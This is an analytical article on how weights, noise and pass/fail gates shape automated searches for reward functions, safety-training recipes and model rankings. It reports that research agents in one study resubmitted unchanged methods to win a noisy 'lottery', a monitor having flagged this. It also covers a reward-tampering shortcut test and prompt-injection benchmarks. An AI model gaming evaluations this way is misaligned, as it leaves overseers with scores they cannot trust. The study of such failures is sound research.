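Averaging several equally noisy metrics reduces the noise, but giving a large weight to a noisy metric can increase it. Suppose the capability score has a standard error of 1 point and the safety score, which comes from a smaller test, has a standard error of 3 points. With equal weights, the combined score has a standard error of √(0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9), or about 1.6 points. With weights of 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on safety, it is 1 point.

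Most of the overstatement is in the noisier metric. For metric i, the expected overstatement is c(N) × wᵢσᵢ² / σ_S, where σ_S is the standard error of the combined score. In the example with equal weights and 150 equally good candidates, the winner's safety score would be about 7.5 points too high and its capability score about 0.8. A developer who reported that safety score would make the model look much safer than it is.

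The variance formula needs extra terms if the errors are correlated. A lucky training run may raise capability and safety together, which makes the combined score noisier than the formula gives without those terms. The same noise can let a candidate pass a safety gate, which is a particular concern in searches for training recipes.

The usual remedy is to test the selected candidates again on new data, as Ma and colleagues did when they retrained with Eureka's final reward functions. They still reported the best of ten checkpoints from each new run, which can inflate the results, but they did this for every method.

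### A search whose finalists fell on fresh seeds

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) compared search scores with later measurements in an experiment where an agent had to find keys and open doors in a small grid world. Each candidate reward function added rewards for four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Twelve numbers set the size of each event's reward and how soon the agent could earn it again.

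Random search and CMA-ES, a standard optimization method, each tried 120 candidate reward functions. Random search drew all of its candidates at random, while CMA-ES began with a broad range and then concentrated on the region around the best ones. The fitness score was the agent's success rate averaged over all of training, two equally weighted tasks, and three random seeds per task. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so a new seed gives a new measurement of the same reward function. The top three candidates from each method were then tested again with ten new seeds per task.

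| Method | Candidate | Search score | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist was ahead of every random-search finalist. With fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists fell and all three random-search finalists rose, which put every random-search finalist ahead of every CMA-ES finalist.

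The noise was large enough to explain the falls. In a later test with 20 seeds, candidate 113's results had a standard deviation of 0.058 on one task and 0.187 on the other. With three seeds per task and equal weights, the combined score has a standard error of about 0.057, and about 90% of its variance comes from the second task. With that much noise, the top scorer among 120 equally good candidates would score about 0.15 too high. This estimate is rough because the candidates were not all equally good, and others may have been more or less noisy than candidate 113.

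Metoyer considers the falls consistent with the winner's curse but notes that the curse does not predict the rises. The random-search finalists were also the best of 120, so they should have fallen too. A competing explanation is that the two groups ran on different sets of fresh seeds, one of which may have been easier. Differences between processors also added noise. Metoyer tested neither explanation. The curse may also have affected CMA-ES more, because it tried many similar candidates near its early winners, and luck matters more when candidates are nearly equal.

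Each method's winner was the finalist with the highest score on the fresh seeds, candidate 113 for CMA-ES and candidate 57 for random search. Candidate 57 did better than candidate 113 on both tasks on those seeds, so it would have won under any weights. In the final test with 20 seeds, candidate 57 was ahead by 0.03 on the first task and behind by 0.055 on the second, so candidate 113 would win at any weight above about 0.36 on the second task, including equal weights. Neither of Metoyer's tests found that candidate 113 was reliably better, so choosing the weights here would mostly mean choosing between two differences that could be noise.

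On a third task, which the search had not used, candidate 113 did clearly better than candidate 57 and better than two simpler training methods. The search had found something useful, even though its scores were too high.

Metoyer also tested whether the selected reward would resist tampering. The test introduced an action, unavailable during the search, that let the agent collect the added reward without doing anything useful. When agents trained with candidate 113's reward had access to this action, their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached in a separate set of runs without the added reward.

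The omitted-metric theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns scores that leave out a quality people care about. The fitness score in this experiment did measure what mattered, which was success, but the training environment did not include the shortcut. No candidate had a chance to use it, so changing the weights on the two tasks could not have made the search select for resistance to it. Metoyer recommends adding the exploits that designers can anticipate to the selection environments, and choosing tasks that differ more in structure.

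## Automated searches for training recipes and checkpoints

Searches for reward functions usually evaluate a robot by one fitness score, but searches for training recipes evaluate a language model, which can lose old abilities while it learns to behave more safely. Of three systems published in 2026, two rank candidates by safety and use gates to protect capability. The third ranks by average capability and has no safety metric.

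### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of language-model agents that try to correct one fault at a time in a small open model. The ten faults include deception, making claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and gets its scores from a separate program. The agents can read one another's results but not the test questions.

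The program scores a method in three steps.

1. For each of three to five safety benchmarks, it calculates the *headroom closed*, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score.
2. It takes the geometric mean of these fractions. If any benchmark is at or below its baseline, the total is zero.
3. It disqualifies the method if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on any capability test lies entirely below the untrained model's interval. The tests cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

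When the total is a geometric mean, dividing each benchmark score by that benchmark's gap doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes every method's total by the same factor. Subtracting the untrained model's score can change the ranking, because it sets that score to zero and a method then has to improve on every benchmark to get a total above zero.

In one of their experiments, the agents optimized a single benchmark for resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model is reading). The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9 and 2.0 percent on two others that measure the same fault. A plain average of the three would be 20.3 percent, whereas the geometric mean is zero.

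In another experiment, the rule did not change how the winners ranked. Chen and colleagues searched for a sycophancy remedy four times, allowing different training methods each time, and the four winners scored 26.4, 18.7, 6.0 and 4.5 percent. They report two of the three benchmark results for each winner, and the third can be calculated from the total. Plain averages would be about 36, 28, 15 and 13 percent, which puts the winners in the same order. A plain average might still have picked different winners within each run.

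### How well the score predicted other tests

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimized for. The team also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model holds conversations with the trained model and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. For this test, they chose the leading method that did best on the unseen benchmark, so the audit results did not affect the choice. Models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.

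For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower ratings are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive score but produced a model that behaved worse than the untrained one. From there to the median, methods with higher scores produced much safer behaviour. Above the median, the methods had nearly the same audit results. A different scoring rule that chose another method from the top half might therefore have produced a model that was about as safe, though eight audited methods are thin evidence for this. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or that such small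 models may have reached their limit, but they tested neither explanation.

### What the capability gate let through

MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and GSM8K scores did so for seven. IFEval scores fell for all ten, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the faults. The method for preventing reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K.

All of these methods passed the capability gate. IFEval and GSM8K were each run with 200 questions, which gives each model's score an interval of roughly 6 points on either side, so two models' intervals overlap unless their scores are about 11 to 13 points apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing the gate rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. Since the ranking ignores capability above the gate, a method that loses 10 points of instruction-following for a small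 safety gain moves up.

The capability gate also affected a comparison with people. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 training methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Human ideas that failed the gate scored zero, even if they made the model much safer, and only four of the seven faults had a human idea that passed with a score above zero. The agents learned after every attempt whether it had passed and could adjust, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about who has better ideas, but it does show that a search with feedback can learn to stay just within a gate's limit.

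Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. A monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 proposed methods and found rule-breaking in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, and one agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Because of the winner's curse, submitting the same model even three times raises its expected best score by 0.85 standard errors. One lucky re-run reached the top three for its fault, though none became a reported winner. An agent that submits many near-copies of a good method gets a similar advantage without breaking a rule.

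### Ten faults in one score

Correcting one fault can worsen another, so Chen and colleagues also ran searches that scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, and twelve more on Qwen2.5-72B. A Petri audit supplied all ten scores.

An ordinary geometric mean would give zero to any method that failed to improve one of the ten. The team therefore used

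score = (n / 10) × (geometric mean of the headroom closed on the n behaviours that improved).

The first factor lowers a method's score for each behaviour it does not improve. However, the formula is flawed, because a method can match or beat another on every behaviour and still score lower. Suppose a method closes 40 percent of the headroom on nine behaviours and none on the tenth. Its score is 0.9 × 40 = 36. If it also closed 1 percent on the tenth, all ten would enter the geometric mean and the score would drop to about 27.7. Improving the tenth behaviour raises the score only if the improvement exceeds 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the geometric mean of the other nine.

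This affected the 32-billion-parameter model's winner, which scored 21.6 and closed 9.4 percent of the headroom on "harmful uplift", the behaviour it improved least. With no improvement there, it would have scored 21.4, and with any improvement below about 8.3 percent, it would have scored even lower. The formula therefore gives a search almost no reward for beginning to improve the hardest behaviour.

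The pass/fail checks mattered much more than the scoring formula. The searches rejected any model that became significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours, produced incoherent text, showed more awareness of being tested, or refused more harmless requests than the original model did. They also kept the capability checks. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the search rejected the highest-scoring submission, which reached 48.0, because it refused too many harmless requests.

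| Behaviour | Headroom closed by the rejected model | Headroom closed by the winner | Rejected model's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 88.3% | 32.5% | 55.8 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 64.5% | 16.7% | 47.8 |
| Self-harm | 57.8% | 13.3% | 44.5 |
| Harmful uplift | 43.2% | 9.4% | 33.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 73.7% | 42.5% | 31.2 |
| Deception | 48.6% | 22.9% | 25.7 |
| Sexual content | 76.7% | 53.7% | 23.0 |
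| Emotional reliance | 30.2% | 14.2% | 16.0 |
| Misinformation | 17.8% | 11.8% | 6.0 |
| Child safety | 30.9% | 37.8% | −6.9 |

The rejected model did better on nine of the ten safety metrics, all except child safety. If those nine had equal weights, it would have the highest weighted average unless child safety carried more than about 82 percent of the weight. The weights among the safety metrics therefore hardly matter here, and the limit on over-refusal decides the winner. Of the 73 submissions that the gates rejected, 69 failed on over-refusal.

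The limit was also very strict. Over-refusal ratings run from 1 to 10, and the original model averaged 1.011. A submission failed if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1.024. The rejected model averaged 1.871, equivalent to about one conversation in five going from no over-refusal to a rating of 5. The winner averaged 1.047 and passed because its interval started at 1.024, right at the limit. On Qwen2.5-72B, the winner scored 38.7 and passed by 0.001. A rival scored 42.8 but failed because its average over-refusal rating was 1.034, compared with the winner's 1.015. Rerunning that audit could easily have reversed both verdicts.

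### A search on a Claude checkpoint

Chen and colleagues used a similar method on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, acted as the researcher and could change only the training data. The search rejected any model that became significantly worse on one of the ten faults, more aware of being tested, or more prone to over-refusal.

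In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison favours the search, which optimized for the same audit used to score it, whereas Anthropic's training has to cover far more than these ten faults. The 65 percent is also the highest of more than 50 noisy measurements, so a fresh audit would probably give a lower figure. Even so, the result shows that this kind of search can work on a model close to release.

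### Separate limits in ReSI

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that improves a model over several rounds. Each round collects harmful requests that the current model answers, tries different ways of training on them in short pilot runs, and runs full training with up to two of these recipes. The next round starts from the best model that passes the gate.

Let M₀ be the original model, Mₜ the current one and M the candidate. The safety gain is

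g = attack success rate of Mₜ − attack success rate of M.

The candidate passes if

- g > 0,
- benign compliance of M ≥ benign compliance of M₀ − ε, and
- instruction-following of M ≥ instruction-following of M₀ − ε.

Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers fully. ε is 3 percentage points. The search selects the passing candidate with the largest g. If none passes, it keeps Mₜ and stops.

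Zheng and colleagues filter candidates with a set of thresholds that they call a "Pareto gate". A candidate can pass while scoring 3 points below the original model on two metrics, so passing doesn't require it to Pareto-dominate any other model. A candidate that loses 4 points of instruction-following fails, even if it gains more safety than any other candidate and is therefore on the Pareto front. Among the candidates that pass, one that blocks even one more harmful request ranks higher, regardless of any difference in instruction-following.

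The search accepted one to three rounds for each of four models. The table shows results before and after the search. The attack benchmark consists of multi-turn conversations and was not part of the search's training data.

| Model | Attack success rate | Benign compliance | Instruction-following | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 | 94.5 → 93.2 | 83.8 → 86.9 |
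| Ministral-3-14B | 100.0 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 | 86.5 → 84.8 | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 | 95.8 → 93.7 | 87.4 → 88.4 |
| Safin-1 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 | 90.1 → 88.3 | 72.2 → 73.7 |

The safety gains were large, and the two gated qualities stayed within 3 points. Instruction-following fell slightly for all four models, as expected when the score doesn't reward it. These two columns are not independent evidence, because Zheng and colleagues also used some of the final test prompts for selection.

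The gate did not include GPQA, a difficult science test, and Ministral lost 5 points on it, or ten of 198 questions. Some of that loss may be noise because it comes from a single run, but the model also lost 3.3 points on a 1,000-question knowledge test. The other three models improved on GPQA, so leaving it out of the gate did them no visible harm. Two other safety-training methods also lowered Ministral's GPQA score, by 3.0 and 4.5 points, so the cause may be how this model responds to safety training in general.

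### How noise affects the two gates

ReSI measures benign compliance on 50 prompts, so each prompt is worth 2 points. With a tolerance of 3 points, a candidate can fail at most one more prompt than the original model. Near 96 percent, the standard error of a 50-prompt score is about 2.8 points, almost as large as the tolerance. The instruction-following gate also uses 50 prompts, but it counts individual instructions and a prompt can contain several, so one failure usually changes the score by less than 2 points.

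The table shows the results of applying both kinds of gate to a made-up capability test on which the original model scored exactly 80 percent, assuming each answer is an independent draw.

| True loss of capability | Chance of passing: overlapping intervals, 200 prompts | Chance of passing: 3-point limit, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99% | 71% |
| 3 points | Over 99% | 51% |
| 6 points | 98% | 32% |
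| 10 points | 76% | 14% |
| 15 points | 21% | 3% |

Noise makes the interval gate easier to pass. A harmless method almost never fails, but a method that lowers capability by 10 points usually passes. Fewer prompts would widen the intervals, and with 50 instead of 200, even a measured drop of 24 points would pass. A team that cut its capability tests to save money would therefore loosen the gate without changing the rule.

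Noise makes the small-sample gate reject more than a quarter of the models that have lost nothing and accept about a third of those that have lost 6 points. In ReSI, a wrong rejection can end the search, because the loop stops when no candidate passes, and a wrong acceptance makes a damaged model the parent.

Repeated attempts add to the second problem. ReSI allows up to three revisions of a recipe in each phase of training and stops revising when one passes. Suppose the original model complied with 96 percent of the harmless prompts and a candidate's true rate is 90 percent. The candidate has about a 25 percent chance of passing on a single attempt. If the revisions changed nothing, it would have about a 68 percent chance of passing at least once in four attempts. This exaggerates the effect, because real revisions are meant to fix the problem, but some of the models that eventually pass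 will have done so by luck.

Both teams test all models on the same prompts, which makes real comparisons less noisy than the table suggests. They could make more use of this by looking only at the prompts where two models' results differ. A stricter option is to reverse the burden of proof and pass a model only if the evidence shows that its loss is smaller than 3 points. Noise would then make the gate harder to pass, so this option needs a lot of data. If both models are 80 percent accurate and their answers are independent, a model with no true loss would need about 960 prompts to have an even chance of passing a one-sided 95 percent test.

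### Limits that move with the parent

ReSI compares every candidate with the original model, so measured losses cannot add up to more than 3 points over several rounds. *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2026) instead compares candidates with a reference that changes during the search. Its system, OpenJarvis, runs a personal assistant on the user's computer. A stronger model in the cloud searches for better settings by editing the assistant's language model, prompts, tools and runtime software.

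Each edit targets one group of failures. The search accepts the edit if the score on that group rises and no other group's score falls by more than 1 percent from its current value. Because the current value changes after each accepted edit, the search could accept ten edits in a row that each lower the same group's score by 1 percent. However, comparing against the current score instead of the starting score prevents one unlucky initial measurement from distorting every later decision.

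OpenJarvis also has a weighted reward for edits that retrain the language model,

0.5 × accuracy − 0.1 × energy − 0.1 × latency − 0.3 × cost.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried other weights and found that the results varied by less than the gain from the search, which averaged 13 to 32 points depending on the model. This bound is loose enough to allow an effect of several points. If the effect was small, one reason may be that the weights affect only part of the search. Changes to the model's parameters made up 16 to 44 percent of accepted edits, depending on the task, and the gate judged the finished system without using these weights. None of the four terms measures safety, so the result shows only that this search was not very sensitive to the balance between accuracy and running costs.

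### Searching by hypervolume, choosing by average

Structured Recipe Optimization (SRO), the recipe search by Liu and colleagues, uses expected hypervolume improvement to decide what to train next and a plain average to decide which checkpoint to keep. A language model proposes recipes for training small Qwen models, and statistical models predict their scores in mathematics, coding and science.

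The two rules also use different scales. The final average gives a point the same weight on every benchmark. For the hypervolume calculation, SRO rescales each benchmark so that the untrained model scores 0 and the official instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 1. For Qwen3-1.7B, the original scores of those two versions differ by 21.4 points on GPQA and 94 points on the tool-use test, so one point on GPQA counts as much as 4.4 points on tool use.

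This difference matters for the model that won with a GPQA score of 16.1. The competing models came from two other systems with the same budget. In PostTrainBench, a benchmark of automated post-training, an agent gets a base model, a set of target tests and a time limit, and must find its own training data. The agent's model scored 27.9 on GPQA. AutoTrainess, which gives the agent a structured workflow, produced a model that scored 30.8. The table compares all three models under three rules, using SRO's reference points for the second and third.

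| Rule | SRO | AutoTrainess | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 45.3 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| Average share of the gap closed | 56.5 | 60.2 | 45.2 |
| Geometric mean of the shares | 43.2 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging on the scale that SRO uses during its search would put AutoTrainess first by 3.7 points, because SRO's model closed 9 percent of the gap on GPQA and AutoTrainess closed 78 percent. The geometric mean reverses the order again. SRO's model solved two of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition, while the two rivals, like the untrained model, solved none and so score zero overall. Whether those two answers should outweigh a 15-point deficit in science is a matter of preference, and choosing a formula settles it even if no one considers the question.

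Liu and colleagues also tested the search without expected hypervolume improvement. The average fell from 45.3 to 41.1 on the smaller model and from 53.8 to 51.9 on the larger one. This does not show that Pareto-based selection helped, because the altered version also removed the statistical models and trained whichever recipe the language model gave the highest confidence rating. A fair test would keep the statistical models and use them to predict improvement in the plain average.

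The hypervolume rule was also used to choose few of the trials. It applies only after five successful trials, and the run on the larger model had nine in total, so at most four were chosen this way. The versions with and without the rule each ran once per model. On both models, the version without it had a better GPQA score (29.7 against 16.1, and 36.4 against 30.8), which suggests that searching by hypervolume does not guarantee a balanced result when the final choice is based on a plain average.

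The winner's curse appears to have been mild in these searches. SRO tested candidates on half of most benchmarks and retested the winner on the full sets. In four runs, the winner's average score changed by 0.0, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.8 points. But the full sets included the questions the search had already used, so the change on new questions alone would be about twice as large.

The agent running the search made a bigger difference than any of these rules. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.4 as the agent, PostTrainBench's average on the smaller model fell from 37.1 to 9.1, and SRO's fell from 45.3 to 41.1.

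### Choosing a checkpoint within one run

A training run produces many checkpoints, and choosing among them requires evaluation but no extra training. In Zheng and colleagues' work on Qwen, a first stage of training produced a model that met the benign-compliance limit but scored 92 percent on instruction-following, below the limit of 95. They trained this model further with reinforcement learning and compared checkpoints.

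| Checkpoint | Attack success, 128 requests | Attack success, 50 harder requests | Benign compliance | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first stage | 2.3% | 26% | 98% | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 20 | 0% | 4% | 98% | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 0.8% | 8% | – | – |

Step 20 is at least as good as the first-stage model on every metric, so a weighted sum with any positive weights would also have preferred it. The choice between steps 20 and 50 is less certain because it depended on three responses, one in the first set of requests and two in the second. The gate's margin was also narrow. The rejected model passed 46 of 50 prompts (92 percent), and the accepted model passed 48 (96 percent).

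The best human idea for reducing deception in Chen and colleagues' study had a more cautious rule. It sorted test prompts into families by the kind of pressure they put on the model, and chose the checkpoint whose worst family had the lowest rate of dishonest answers, subject to limits on hedging and other side effects. This is a max-min rule with gates. If every checkpoint failed a capability check, the proposal was to move the trained parameters part of the way back toward the original model:

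merged parameters = original + c × (trained − original), with c between 0 and 1.

The coefficient c works like a safety weight that a developer can adjust after training. Each value of c gives a new candidate that needs only to be evaluated, not trained. Choosing between two models at random gives average scores on the straight line between theirs, but merging their parameters can give better or worse scores than that.

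Merging several trained models requires a coefficient for each, and testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute. *MAP* (2025), a paper on model merging, instead evaluates a limited number of merges and fits a quadratic function that predicts each metric from the coefficients. This takes at least six merges for two coefficients and 45 for eight, because the quadratic has that many unknown numbers. The method then calculates an approximate Pareto front from the fitted functions, and the developer picks a point on it after seeing the trade-offs, rather than choosing weights in advance. However, a point may look good because the fitted functions overestimate performance there. The developer therefore needs to build and measure the chosen merge before relying on its predicted safety score.

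## Re-scoring published model results under other weights

A researcher can re-score a published table by keeping the models' separate test scores and recalculating the ranking with different weights, metrics or rules for combining scores. Repeating this many times shows how often the top model changes and how far the others move in the ranking.

### Kendall's tau

A common measure of how far two rankings agree is *Kendall's tau*. It checks every pair of candidates to see whether both rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, with no ties,

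τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1.

Raising the safety weight from 0.42 to 0.44 changes the order of the four made-up candidates from A, C, B, D to C, A, B, D. One of the six pairs, A and C, swaps, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, but the winner is different. In a longer table, swapping the top two hardly affects tau. With 13 candidates there are 78 pairs, and tau is 0.974 after the swap. With 4,576 candidates, it is 0.9999998.

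Tau can also be low when the winner stays the same. If the top candidate of 13 stays first and the other 12 reverse their order, tau is −0.69. Tau mostly reflects the order of the lower candidates, which does not affect a search that keeps only the best one.

### Random weights on a capability leaderboard

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by their average on six capability benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) re-scored 4,576 models using 10,000 random sets of weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. The distribution's parameter α controls how unequal the weights are, but their average is always one sixth.

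| α | Standard deviation of each weight | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 63% |

At α = 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely, and 23 different models took first place. At α = 0.1, one benchmark has more than two thirds of the weight on average, so the test is close to ranking models on a single benchmark. The 12 percent figure is more relevant to a team that roughly agrees on equal weights but argues about the details. When the weights were close to equal, the original leader stayed first in 88 percent of draws.

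The model that ranked first under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. That is still in the top tenth, but someone choosing a model for mathematics would have better options.

Sha and Zhao also removed benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, ranks models almost exactly as the reasoning benchmark BBH does, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing it gave a tau of 0.946, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth place, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Removing IFEval, the benchmark least related to the others, changed the order much more, with a tau of 0.83.

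They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights, because the best set of four benchmarks reproduced the full ranking with a tau of 0.943 and the worst with only 0.764. However, they measured the effect of random weights by counting new leaders, which is not comparable with tau. Dropping a benchmark also changes the weights. The result does show that people debating whether a test should count for 15 or 20 percent can overlook a larger decision about which tests to include.

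It may seem odd that weights matter at all when the benchmarks overlap so much. Sha and Zhao measure the overlap by splitting the variation in scores into independent directions with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and calculating

effective dimensionality = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The result would be 1 if all six scores rose and fell together, and 6 if they varied independently by equal amounts. The leaderboard's value is 1.7. But when Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and examined 500 at a time, the value fell to 1.4 in the upper middle of the table and rose to 2.5 among the strongest models. The six scores are therefore less closely correlated among the models that could win than among those just below them.

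### Tables that include safety

All six of those benchmarks measure capability. In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, Steinle (2025) applied random weights to two trustworthiness benchmarks. The method, *preference sampling*, draws many sets of weights, finds the winner under each, and scores every model by the share of draws it wins.

One of the benchmarks Steinle used was DecodingTrust, which Javaloy and colleagues had re-ranked with COPA. Steinle took its results for eight models from 2023. With equal weights on the eight metrics, Llama-2 7B led with 74.7, followed by GPT-3.5 with 72.5 and GPT-4 with 69.2. Putting 60 percent of the weight on the three robustness metrics, which test how well a model handles misleading or unfamiliar inputs, moved GPT-4 into first place. Putting 30 percent of the weight on avoiding toxic language gave Llama-2 7B a lead of more than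 8 points.

GPT-4's lead under the robustness weights was less than 0.1 points. If the three robustness metrics share one weight equally and the other five metrics share the rest, the published scores give these winners:

| Total weight on robustness | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 49% | Llama-2 |
| 49% to 59% | GPT-3.5 |
| Above 59% | GPT-4 |

Steinle's three example weightings never selected GPT-3.5, because none of them fell within its narrow range.

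The broader pattern also appeared on the second benchmark, TrustLLM, which covers 21 models. On both benchmarks, GPT-4 won most draws when the random weights favoured robustness, and Llama-2 won most when they favoured privacy. This change in winner reflects real differences in what the models do well, not just noise between models with similar scores.

A model's share of wins can differ a lot from its average score. On TrustLLM, Ernie had the second-highest average but never won a draw of the weights, while Open-Assistant came 17th and won about 10 percent of draws. This is partly because Steinle sampled weights twice, first to merge detailed scores into categories and then to merge the categories. The first step exaggerates leads. GPT-4's average robustness score was 98.9 and the runner-up's was 79.8, but their shares of wins were 99.7 percent and zero. The shares also depend on which other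 models are compared, and Steinle suggests that GPT-4 may have won fewer draws on DecodingTrust because GPT-3.5 was included.

Even with up to 100 million draws of the weights, only 4 of the 7 models on the Pareto front won on DecodingTrust, and only 5 of 11 on TrustLLM. Given enough draws, every supported candidate will eventually win, but not every model on the front, as Steinle expected. Some of the models that didn't win may still do so in a tiny range of weights.

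### Adding costs and thresholds

Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Compass*, re-scored models from the point of view of an organization choosing one to deploy. Their score is

predicted value to users − λ × cost,

and they can add gates. In one case study, they used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 models. They sorted the users into three groups by what predicted their satisfaction, and estimated a separate value function for each. The table shows which models the method recommended.

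| Rule | Ethics-focused users | Safety-focused users | General users | One model for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | Cohere Command | GPT-4-1106 | Cohere Command | GPT-4-1106 |
| Low weight on cost | Pythia 12B | GPT-4-1106 | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B |
| High weight on cost | Pythia 12B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B |
| Low weight on cost, one gate | Mistral 7B | GPT-4-1106 | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B |
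| Low weight on cost, two gates | Llama-2 7B | GPT-4-1106 | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B |

Adding cost changed the single model chosen for everyone, but neither the higher cost weight nor the gates changed it again. The gates changed the choice only for the ethics-focused group, whose original low-cost choice did not pass the gates. In a second case study, on healthcare questions, the single choice differed under only one of the five rules, the one that gave cost a high weight.

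The cost term mattered partly because of its scale. Value to users runs from 0 to 1, but GPT-4's listed price is 37.5, so even the "low" cost weight of 0.05 subtracts 1.9 from its final score.

### When a safety test tracks capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Adding such a benchmark to a capability score can amount to counting capability twice.

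A theorem by Sha and Zhao shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two metrics are standardized to have the same variance, and their correlation is ρ. Their equally weighted sum has a correlation of

√((1 + ρ)/2)

with each of them. Any other positive weights make the sum correlate less with one of the two. If a safety test has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, the equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.97 with capability alone. A developer would get almost the same ranking without the safety test. If the correlation is 0.3, the figure falls to 0.81, so the safety test has a real effect. If it is −0.64, the figure is only 0.42, and the combined score is a poor guide to either metric.

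Later results do not settle how common strong correlations are. In PRISM, Digalakis and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups measurements that vary together, to reduce nine scores per model to two factors. One factor included users' safety ratings and two general benchmarks, and the other included the creativity, fluency and helpfulness ratings. A deployer who asked for more of the "safety" factor would therefore partly be asking for a more capable model. But the TrustLLM averages that Steinle published show a weaker link. Truthfulness is probably the TrustLLM category closest to capability, and its correlation with safety is only about 0.32 across the 21 models.

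A correlation also depends on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, correlated at about 0.5 across the whole leaderboard but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 well-known models. The mix of model sizes explains part of the reversal, because larger models tend to do better on both tests. Adjusting for size lowered the correlation across the whole leaderboard to 0.32 and left the correlation in the subset almost unchanged.

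In automated search, the candidates often all come from one base model and have the same size, so a safety test that tracks capability across a public leaderboard might not do so among 50 training recipes for a single model. Developers would need to calculate the correlation among their own candidates. A strong correlation would mean that the safety score adds less new information than its weight suggests. It wouldn't prove that the test is useless, since better reasoning could make a model safer.

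### Cases where the top places held

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of prompting four language models, and changing how it combines competence and safety scores hardly affected the result. The competence score covers three tests of moral judgment, and the safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless requests. The main ranking uses the harmonic mean of the two scores, which penalizes imbalance between them. The table shows five of the ten methods.

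| Prompting method | Competence | Safety | Harmonic mean | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with reasoning | 0.967 | 0.686 | 0.803 | 0.826 | 0.814 |
| Examples only | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.821 | 0.812 |
| Role prompting | 0.934 | 0.636 | 0.757 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| Plan, then solve | 0.894 | 0.512 | 0.651 | 0.703 | 0.676 |
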